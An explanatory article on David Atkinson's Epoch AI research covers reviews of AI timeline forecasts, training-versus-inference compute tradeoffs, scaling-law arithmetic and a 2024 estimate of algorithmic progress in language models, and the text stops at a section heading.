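# David Atkinson's work at Epoch AI on AI timelines, inference compute and algorithmic progress

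## Atkinson's role at Epoch and the 2023 review of AI timeline forecasts

David Atkinson is a computer scientist who worked as a staff researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies and forecasts trends in machine learning. He now studies the inner workings of language models at Northeastern University. He co-wrote three works for Epoch: a review of forecasts of transformative AI (January 2023), a report on the tradeoff between computing power spent on training a model and on running it (July 2023), and a paper on how fast language-model algorithms improve (March 2024).

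Atkinson attended Deep Springs College and took a degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of Colorado, Boulder, according to Epoch's staff biographies. He was not one of Epoch's seven founders. On his website, he mentions language research under Chenhao Tan at Colorado and work as a software engineer at an agricultural startup before Epoch. He began a PhD with David Bau and Byron Wallace on 5 September 2023, so the third work came out after he had left Epoch. His website still describes him as a first-year student, but Bau's CV, which is newer, lists him among the doctoral students Bau has advised. A paper from October 2026, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau), looks for signs within a model that its reports about itself are accurate.

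The Epoch works share several technical terms. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Compute is an amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per training token, so a model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Inference means running the finished model, which uses compute every time someone asks a question. Researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, because the quantities vary so widely; 0.7 OOM is a factor of about five. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. Loss falls as either one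 grows, but each further doubling helps less than the one before.

### Ten forecasts

The first of the three works is Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, by Keith Wynroe, Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla. It covers ten forecasts of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, a term Epoch uses for AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. The most influential forecast is based on how much compute a transformative system would need and when anyone could afford it. Five of the ten come from explicit models, which compute a probability for each year from numerical assumptions. The other five are judgments by individuals or groups, who may have studied the models but follow no formula. The review treats the models as material for a prior, or starting estimate, and the judgments as posteriors, which already take in whatever else the forecaster knows.

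They also divided the models into inside and outside views. An inside-view model uses details of the technology, such as growth in compute. An outside-view model uses few of those details and is based on how often comparable things have happened before.

| Forecast | Kind | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model, inside view | 8% | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
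| Semi-informative priors | Model, outside view | 6% | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | Model, outside view | 4% | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model, inside view | 1% | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | Model, outside view | 3% | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | Judgment | 12% | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
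| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra, personal | Judgment | 15% | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgment | 24% | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |

The weights express how far Epoch's staff trusted each forecast relative to the other four in its group.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates the computation needed for general intelligence from the one known case, the human brain. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. Another is all the computation evolution performed to produce the human brain. Others take the number of parameters in the brain or the genome and estimate the computation needed to train a model of that size, which also requires a guess about how much computation the model must do on each pass. The resulting requirements run from 10²⁴ FLOP, at the bottom of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵² FLOP, at the top of the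 evolution anchor. Cotra weights the anchors to get a single distribution of requirements, then estimates when a developer could pay for each amount. That depends on the price of hardware, the willingness to spend, and the rate of algorithmic progress, which the 2024 paper was meant to measure.

This model dates arrival to when affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, reaches a fixed requirement, so a small error in the growth rate can move the date by years. If the shortfall is ten orders of magnitude (OOM), closing it takes 20 years at 0.5 OOM a year and about 14 years at 0.7. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a collection of reader comments on a retrospective of the model, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes its title from this objection.

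Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors use almost none of this. Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and asks what someone who knew only that should expect. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds after n failures. Counting one trial a year from 1956, when the field was named, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives 1 in 66 for the following year and about 32% for success by 2050. But the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which was implausible in 1956. Davidson therefore chooses a more sensible first-trial probability. With an illustrative value of 1 in 300, the chance after n failures becomes 1/(n + 300), and the probability by 2050 drops to about 8%. The review's figure is 11% because Davidson averages over many such rules. Some of them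 count researcher-years or compute as trials instead of calendar years, so a fast-growing field goes through its trials more quickly.

The insights-based model puts a probability distribution on the share of necessary discoveries that researchers have already made, then assumes the rest will arrive at the steady pace observed since 1945. The phase-transitions model builds on Robin Hanson's work on how many times the world economy doubled between one mode of production and the next, such as farming and industry, and estimates when the next transition will come. The brain-emulation model instead forecasts the year in which computing hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience would together suffice to simulate a whole human brain. In each of many simulations, it draws a random date for each of the four and takes the latest.

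The judgments come from very different people. AI Impacts, a research project on AI trends, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences; 738 of 4,271 replied, and those with short timelines may have been more likely to reply. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, 314 users had answered the question by October 2022. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong competition records, and eight of them took part. Cotra's personal forecast updates Cotra's own model from two years earlier, moving the median from 2052 to 2040. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the table.

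### From ten forecasts to two

Eight members of Epoch's staff supplied the weights. For each model, they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially right. For each judgment, they estimated how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. The authors scaled each person's numbers to sum to one and averaged them. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a long right tail, to the known points of each forecast. This gave a probability for every year, including years the forecaster hadn't mentioned.

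They used a different rule to combine the forecasts in each group. For the models, they took a weighted linear average, multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results. This follows from the law of total probability if the weights are the probabilities that each model's assumptions are the true ones. The result was a 27% probability by 2050, with a median of 2089.

For the judgments, they used the weighted geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% becomes 1.5. The rule raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight and multiplies the results, which is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the log odds. The weighted log odds from the table's 2050 column are, in order, −0.03, 0.12, 0.16, 0.07 and −0.03. They sum to about 0.29, which corresponds to odds of 1.34 and reproduces the combined probability of 57%.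 The median of the combined judgments was 2045.

Having two rules matters when the inputs disagree sharply. For two equally weighted forecasts of 1% and 50%, the linear average is about 26%, while the geometric mean of odds is 9% because confident forecasts influence it more. That extra influence makes sense for people, since someone who says 1% presumably knows something. It makes less sense for models, because a confident forecast from a model with false assumptions is no reason to mark down another model that may be right.

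In the table, the combined model forecast for 2050 appears more sensitive to the weights than to the choice of rule, although Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla warned that the forecast was sensitive to both, and more so to the rule. Applying the geometric rule to the five model entries gives 24%, and the linear rule gives 29%. Using a single staff member's weights changes the linear result much more. The weights of the respondent who gave biological anchors 0.14 would give about 16%, and those of the respondent who gave it 0.83 would give about 41%. Doing the same with the judgment-based forecasts moves the 2050 figure only between 54% and 59%.

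### How far to trust the numbers

The review averaged fitted curves, which evidently miss some of the points they should pass through. The table's entries for 2050 average 29%, but the published average is 27%. For 2030, the five inputs average about 6%, but the published average is 8%, equal to the highest input. The clearest case is Karnofsky, who had put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. The curve was fitted only to the last two figures, and it gave a 10% chance by 2024 and 24% by 2030. Atkinson and the other authors said they expected this extrapolation to misrepresent some of Karnofsky's views, which is a good reason to treat the table's figures for early years as rough.

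A harder problem is that the ten forecasts concern different events. Samotsvety's forecasters predicted a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The brain-emulation model predicts a technology that would merely be sufficient for TAI. The follow-up survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023 shows how much the wording can matter. It asked some questions about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation. Although the two sound nearly equivalent, VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported medians of 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. That 69-year gap is wider than the 44 years between the review's two medians.

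Readers raised further doubts when Sevilla shared *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum. One wished it were easier to see how independent the forecasts were. They do overlap, since Cotra appears twice, once as a model and once as a person using that model, and the staff members who trusted one tended to trust the other. Another reader objected to averaging brain emulation with the rest. A linear average treats the models as rival accounts of which only one is true, but brain emulation is a separate route that could succeed whatever happens in machine learning. Sevilla replied that the outside-view models already allow for it implicitly. With a weight of 0.03, the emulation model hardly affects the 2050 figure. The objection has some force for later dates, because anyone who accepted the emulation model's 88% by 2100, and counted emulation as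 transformative, could not also accept the combined 54%.

The weights are the opinions of a small team of eight people, all from the same organisation. The team called them a rough guide to relative trustworthiness, and did not say how much weight the models should get as a group relative to the judgments. The review looked for forecasts with a detailed explanation and a usable probability distribution. It excluded Daniel Kokotajlo's short timelines because they lacked such an explanation, and David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, an influential study of long-run economic growth, because it lacked such a distribution. The review also includes no forecasts from financial markets. Sevilla told a reader that extracting a forecast from interest rates would take several assumptions about growth after TAI, and that as far as he knew nobody had done it.

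### How timelines have moved since

After the review first came out, Samotsvety published an update with considerably shorter timelines than those in its September 2022 report, largely because its members had switched from outside-view to inside-view reasoning. The authors revised their table to match. Within the year, the AI Impacts survey, the judgment Epoch's staff trusted least, also shifted earlier. Its median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, two years from the review's combined judgment.

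Forecasts for the next year or two are easier to score, and recent ones have mostly been too slow. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, checked 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey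 of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

The errors varied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against a result of 40.7%. Forecasters in that survey also did well on a test of AI research engineering, but on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. So forecasters could get a year's progress about right when they had fresh results to extrapolate from. Todd similarly attributes the longer misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's own numbers fell between the slower and faster trends, and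 the faster trend held.

Epoch's staff gave Samotsvety and Metaculus 63% of the judgment weight, largely out of trust in their forecasting ability, while noting that nobody knew how accurate Metaculus users were on distant AI questions. Todd's results bear on that weighting because they suggest that skill in other fields carries over poorly to this one. The review's selection rule also excluded Kokotajlo, and with him the most aggressive view. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, which Todd ranks among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. That could hardly have been known in January 2023, and the rule was reasonable for readers who wanted to inspect the reasoning behind each forecast.

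Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger change came in November, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Based on this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

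Others remain far from that. In June 2026, the LEAP panel, a group of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, put its median for artificial general intelligence at 2050, according to a comparison of current forecasts in Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's definition requires the AI to beat top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. Todd found the same panel's benchmark forecasts too slow, but this is only weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because scoring well on a benchmark is different from doing nearly all office work. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Epoch defines TAI by effects of that kind.

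The podcast host Rob Wiblin weighed the same evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026). He brought his own estimate forward by about a year, and quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that timelines of one to four years are "consistent with existing trends". He still thought the mid-2030s possible, for two reasons. The first was that models had become very good at coding, where a computer can check the result, but remained poor at messy work such as running a café, and nobody outside the companies knew how far training on the first kind of task improves the second. The other was that by 2030 the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer grow by taking chips from other buyers, so training compute, the quantity biological anchors extrapolates, would grow more slowly.

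## Trading training compute against inference compute

Developers can also improve an AI system without a bigger training run by using more compute each time the model answers. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Pablo Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute can replace inference compute, and vice versa, at the same level of performance. Epoch published the report on 28 July 2023, over a year before companies began selling models built to reason for longer before answering.

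The report distinguishes the compute needed to run a model once from the compute needed to run it over its whole life. Running it once means one pass through the model, which produces one token and takes about two FLOP per parameter. As a rule of thumb, a pass takes about the square root of the training compute. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so if developers increase the data in proportion to the parameters, training compute grows with the square of model size, while the compute for a pass grows only in proportion to model size. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ to run once, so training it took as much compute as a trillion passes.

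A popular model can quickly exceed a trillion passes. In the report's example, 300 million people each send one 1,000-token query a day, which takes 110 trillion passes a year. The optimal amount of training text for a model of GPT-3's size is 3.5 trillion tokens, and training on each token takes three times as much compute as a pass, so a year of use takes about ten times as much compute as training. A company with that many users has good reason to train for longer if the resulting model needs less compute to run. Someone who needs only a few hundred answers has reason to train for less time and use more compute on each answer.

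### Overtraining a smaller model

The combinations of training and inference compute that give the same performance form a curve on a chart. The report measures each technique by its "span of efficient exchange", the part of that curve where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1, meaning that saving 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) of one kind of compute requires less than 0.6 OOM more of the other. Ege Erdil reproduced these spans in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

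| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | No change |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Falls to zero near perfect play |
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | Slightly wider |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Wider |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | No change |
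| Chain of thought | not measured | not measured | Unknown |

Overtraining means giving a smaller model more text than would be optimal for its training budget. The scaling law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs shows what this costs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

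With a training budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, for example, the loss is lowest for a model with 33 billion parameters trained on about 3 trillion tokens, where the size penalty is 0.108 and the data penalty is 0.131. A model a fifth of that size, with 6.6 billion parameters, needs 0.7 OOM less compute to generate each token. Its size penalty is 0.187, so the data penalty has to fall to 0.052 to keep the loss at 1.93. The data penalty shrinks slowly as text is added, and dividing it by 2.5 takes 26 times as much text, about 80 trillion tokens. Training a fifth of the parameters on 26 times the tokens takes roughly five times as much compute.

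Each further saving in inference compute requires more extra training compute than the last. With these constants, the marginal rate reaches 6 to 1 when the model is about 6.5 times smaller and training compute has grown about 17-fold. This trades 1.2 OOM of training compute for 0.8 OOM of inference compute, which is close to the span in the table. If the model were more than about ten times smaller, no amount of text would restore the loss, because the size penalty alone would exceed the original two penalties combined. The two penalties are always in the same proportion at the optimum, so the ratios are the same for any budget and the span doesn't change as models grow.

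Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the constants were wrong, because Hoffmann's team had rounded them too far and its fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) puts the optimum at about 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens, close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. With the refitted constants, the fivefold cut in inference compute requires about 14 times the training compute instead of five, and the largest possible cut is about sevenfold. This rules out the claim in the 2023 report's overview that a developer could match Chinchilla with a tenth of the inference compute by using 100 times the training compute. Even the fivefold cut requires extrapolating far beyond Hoffmann's experiments,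 which used at most 500 billion tokens.

Companies have moved in this direction anyway. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. The paper calls this 290 times the recommended ratio, but it is about 290 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the usual recommendation of 20.

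### Search, pruning, sampling and chains of thought

Monte Carlo tree search suits games and other problems that involve a series of moves. A network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and the search uses those estimates to explore many continuations before choosing a move. A smaller network can match a larger one by searching more. Toby Ord (2025) reports in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. The span of this tradeoff disappears as a network approaches perfect play, because search then has few mistakes left to correct.

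Pruning removes the connections that contribute least to a trained network. Like overtraining, it uses more compute in training to produce a model that needs less compute to run. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that the saving in inference compute grows by only 0.08 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of training compute, although the exchange rate between training and inference compute also improves.

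With repeated sampling, the model produces many answers and the developer keeps one. If the chance of a right answer is p on each try, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 samples and a 99% chance in 5,000. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) found that the share of problems solved at least once often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude.

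A right answer among 5,000 is useful only if the developer can find it. A computer can run a program against automatic tests or check a formal proof with very little compute, so the developer can keep sampling until something passes. This allows 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute to replace 3 OOM of training compute. Where checking is difficult or mistakes are serious, the developer has to choose among the candidates less reliably, and more samples soon stop helping. For AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that saving 1 OOM of training took about 1.5 OOM of inference. They expected few economically important tasks to allow easy checking, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. They probably underrated software, given how good models have since become at coding.

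With chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2023 developers either used it or didn't, so there was no curve to measure.

The savings from two techniques add up only if the techniques work in different ways. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so using both saves little more than using one, while overtraining combines well with tree search. Villalobos and Atkinson found cases where the savings added up in full, but they thought these cases were unusual and estimated a realistic total of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. The total could rise to 6 or more when outputs are easy to check.

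Roberts and colleagues studied overtraining combined with repeated sampling, which the 2023 report did not work out. A smaller model uses less compute per sample, so it can generate more samples with the same inference compute. The researchers added a term for the number of samples, G/k^γ, to the scaling law, which they fitted to 106 models, and looked for the best model under separate limits on training and inference compute. They tested models on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. An overtrained model with 37 million parameters could generate 27 samples within the inference limit and found a right answer 49.9% of the time, compared with two samples and 27.3% for a conventionally trained model with 455 million parameters.

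The advantage held on all eight of their tasks, but they counted a question as solved if any sample was right, which assumes that checking the samples takes no resources. On three of the four tasks from existing benchmarks, both models scored below 2%. No model in the study had more than a billion parameters, so the result gives reason to expect the same at larger sizes but doesn't demonstrate it.

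### Stronger versions that cost more to run

Villalobos and Atkinson used these numbers to warn that a regulator who looks only at training compute, or only at the version on public sale, could underestimate what a company can already do. A company with millions of users will adjust its model to be cheap to run, but it can also run a version with far more inference compute for its own staff or a few customers. For some tasks, this version may match a model with 2 OOM more training compute, which they compared to the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, leaving out algorithmic progress.

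Ord points out that if each copy of a model needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This limits the danger, but it is little protection against someone who needs only a few good answers, for example about how to obtain a biological weapon.

The report wrongly expected the stronger versions to stay off the mass market. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of its reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to make long chains of thought productive. It sold the models to the public and charged ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) says in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that, on some benchmarks, an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Some of that gain comes from the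 extra training that reasoning models get, rather than from inference. Still, the companies' capabilities stayed somewhat ahead of the products they sold. OpenAI, for example, demonstrated o3 with 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

Erdil used the exchange rate to predict how companies would divide their compute. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and each extra OOM of training lets it cut inference by one OOM. By training with ten times as much compute and cutting inference tenfold, it gets the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if β OOM of training replaces α OOM of inference, total compute is lowest when a share α/(α + β) goes to training. At the average rate for overtraining, 1.2 OOM of training for 0.7 OOM of inference, that share is about 37%. By this argument, the tenfold excess of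 inference in the 2023 example should not last, since the company could save money by using more compute for training and less for inference.

OpenAI's use of compute seemed to fit the prediction. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A training run of around 10 trillion tokens, each needing three times as much compute, uses roughly the same amount in total. Erdil thought that if the prediction failed, it would most likely be because companies had exhausted the available tradeoffs. Under the refitted scaling law, overtraining hits that limit at a sevenfold cut, which a company with fast-growing demand could reach. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla reported on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

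Falling prices also narrow the gap between expensive and cheap versions. Ord had argued that the move to inference creates a lasting cost, because companies pay for inference every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and after allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a capability that takes 100 times the normal inference budget becomes affordable in two to three years. The trend may look faster than it is, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks. If the trend holds even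 roughly, many people will soon have the capabilities of today's expensive versions.

### Training-compute thresholds

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶, as did a now-rescinded US executive order. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord warned that inference scaling threatened to break this approach. In his October version, he says only that it complicates matters.

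In both versions, Ord gives the example of a 10²⁴ FLOP model that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a 10²⁷ FLOP model. This follows from his rule of thumb that one order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, so four are worth 2.8. The 2023 report supports a similar rate for sampling when answers are hard to check, but only up to 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference. When answers are easy to check, the tradeoff extends past four orders of magnitude, but each order of magnitude of training takes two of inference, which would bring the model to about 10²⁶ FLOP. The example therefore overstates the equivalent training compute by about a factor of ten, though even the lower figure is well over the EU's threshold. Ord also notes that current methods often reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help.

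Ruiloba Portilla tested the tradeoff between training and inference compute on recent models during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, which has proposed an international agreement prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), but the ratio is 14, which is 1.2 OOM. The corrected figure still agrees with the 2023 rule that saving 1 OOM of either training or inference compute requires somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other.

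Token counts are an imperfect measure of compute because smaller models use less compute per token. If both groups were trained compute-optimally, the smaller models would have about a third of the parameters, and the difference in FLOP would be only about 0.7 OOM. The training figures are also mostly estimates, so this comparison can't show whether inference takes slightly less or slightly more compute than the report estimated.

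A cleaner comparison uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, although the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Each rate is estimated from only two settings, low and high effort. But if harder tasks generally favour the larger model, extra inference compute will be a poor substitute for training compute on the tasks regulators worry about most, and a training-compute threshold will still cover the most capable systems.

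Ord prefers to fix this by testing what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account, and the AI Act lets regulators designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which SB 53 doesn't allow. Another option is a lower training compute threshold for models built to use a lot of inference, but this would be harder to apply because officials would have to decide which models qualify.

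Inference can also improve the next model. AlphaGo Zero played against itself using search, trained its network to choose the moves that search had found, and repeated the process with the better network. Within 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a company do the same successfully with language models. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for it were improving, since models had become smaller and cheaper to run, but could not tell whether anyone was doing it. Compute used this way does count towards the EU's threshold. But a model above the threshold is subject to oversight only when a company puts it on the EU market, so the company could repeat the process many times in private first.

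## How the 2024 paper measures algorithmic progress

Better architectures, training procedures and data also let a new language model match an older one with less training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which Atkinson wrote with eight co-authors, estimates how fast these methods improve. It gives the rate as a doubling time, the time in which better methods alone help as much as doubling the training compute. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and chain of thought. A revised version of the preprint, with different numbers, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later in 2024.

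### Fitting a curve instead of picking a target

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old model and see how much compute newer ones need to match it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image classification in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the measured rate depends heavily on the target. Old methods need only a little more compute to reach an easy target but might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so new methods seem to save far more when the target is hard. Changing the target could change the measured rate about tenfold.

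Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to 124 image classifiers, using each one's compute, data and publication year. After accounting for compute and data, they counted any improvement associated with publication year as algorithmic progress. By this measure, compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Both then worked on the 2024 paper, which applies the same idea to language models.

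The paper measures language models' performance by perplexity, because researchers had been reporting it for over a decade. It uses three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper articles. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

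Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. About 231 had all the data the formula requires: a perplexity score, a publication date, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. They left out models that look up text while running, pruned models and models trained to imitate others, because these probably scale differently. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper, so that closely related models aren't counted as independent evidence. One paper, for example, had supplied 14 versions of Meta's OPT.

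### The formula and the doubling time

In the plain scaling law, a parameter or a training token is equally useful in any year. The 2024 paper lets both become more useful over time:

L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that always remains. Y is the publication date as a decimal year, and Y₀ is a reference year. The exponents α_param and β_data set how quickly the loss falls as models and datasets grow, while α_year and β_year set how quickly it falls with time alone. A and B set the size of the two penalties and differ between benchmarks. E is set to zero in the main fits because the data couldn't determine it.

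In the 2024 paper's formula, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(α_year/α_param) and the data by e^(β_year/β_data). The results are called effective parameters and effective data. The formula assumes that everyone who publishes at the same time has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this rules out one company having better algorithms than another in the same year.

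Effective data doubles after a time T_D for which e^(T_D × β_year/β_data) equals 2. Taking logarithms gives the doubling time, and the same step works for parameters:

T_D = (β_data/β_year) × ln 2

T_N = (α_param/α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D. Since doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

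The preprint's estimates are 0.068 for α_param, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β_data and 0.036 for β_year. They give:

- T_N = (0.068/0.004) × 0.693 = 11.8 years
- T_D = (0.040/0.036) × 0.693 = 0.77 years, or 9.2 months
- T_C = 1/(1/11.8 + 1/0.77) = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

The published figure is 8.4 months because the authors refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and took the median.

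On these numbers, effective data grows about 2.5-fold a year, while effective parameters grow by only 6%. The growth in effective data includes any improvement in text quality, which the formula can't separate from better use of the same text.

Each doubling time is an exponent divided by a yearly rate, so a lower exponent means faster measured progress. The fitted exponents are far below the 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann's team found. Ho and colleagues suspect this is because of the range of their data. Around 80% of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, Hoffmann's scaling law has nearly the same slope as an older one with a much lower exponent, so the two laws are hard to tell apart using this data.

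The split between parameters and data is also much less certain than the total. The 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and from −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. Both include zero, so neither rate is statistically significant. Both terms of the formula shrink with time, so a fit can attribute the same improvement to either one. Resamples that gave a lower α_year tended to give a higher β_year, so the combined rate varied much less. The figure of 11.8 years for parameters is therefore unreliable. In the NeurIPS version α_year is −0.001, which would mean that newer models use their parameters slightly less efficiently.

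### Choosing among 90 specifications

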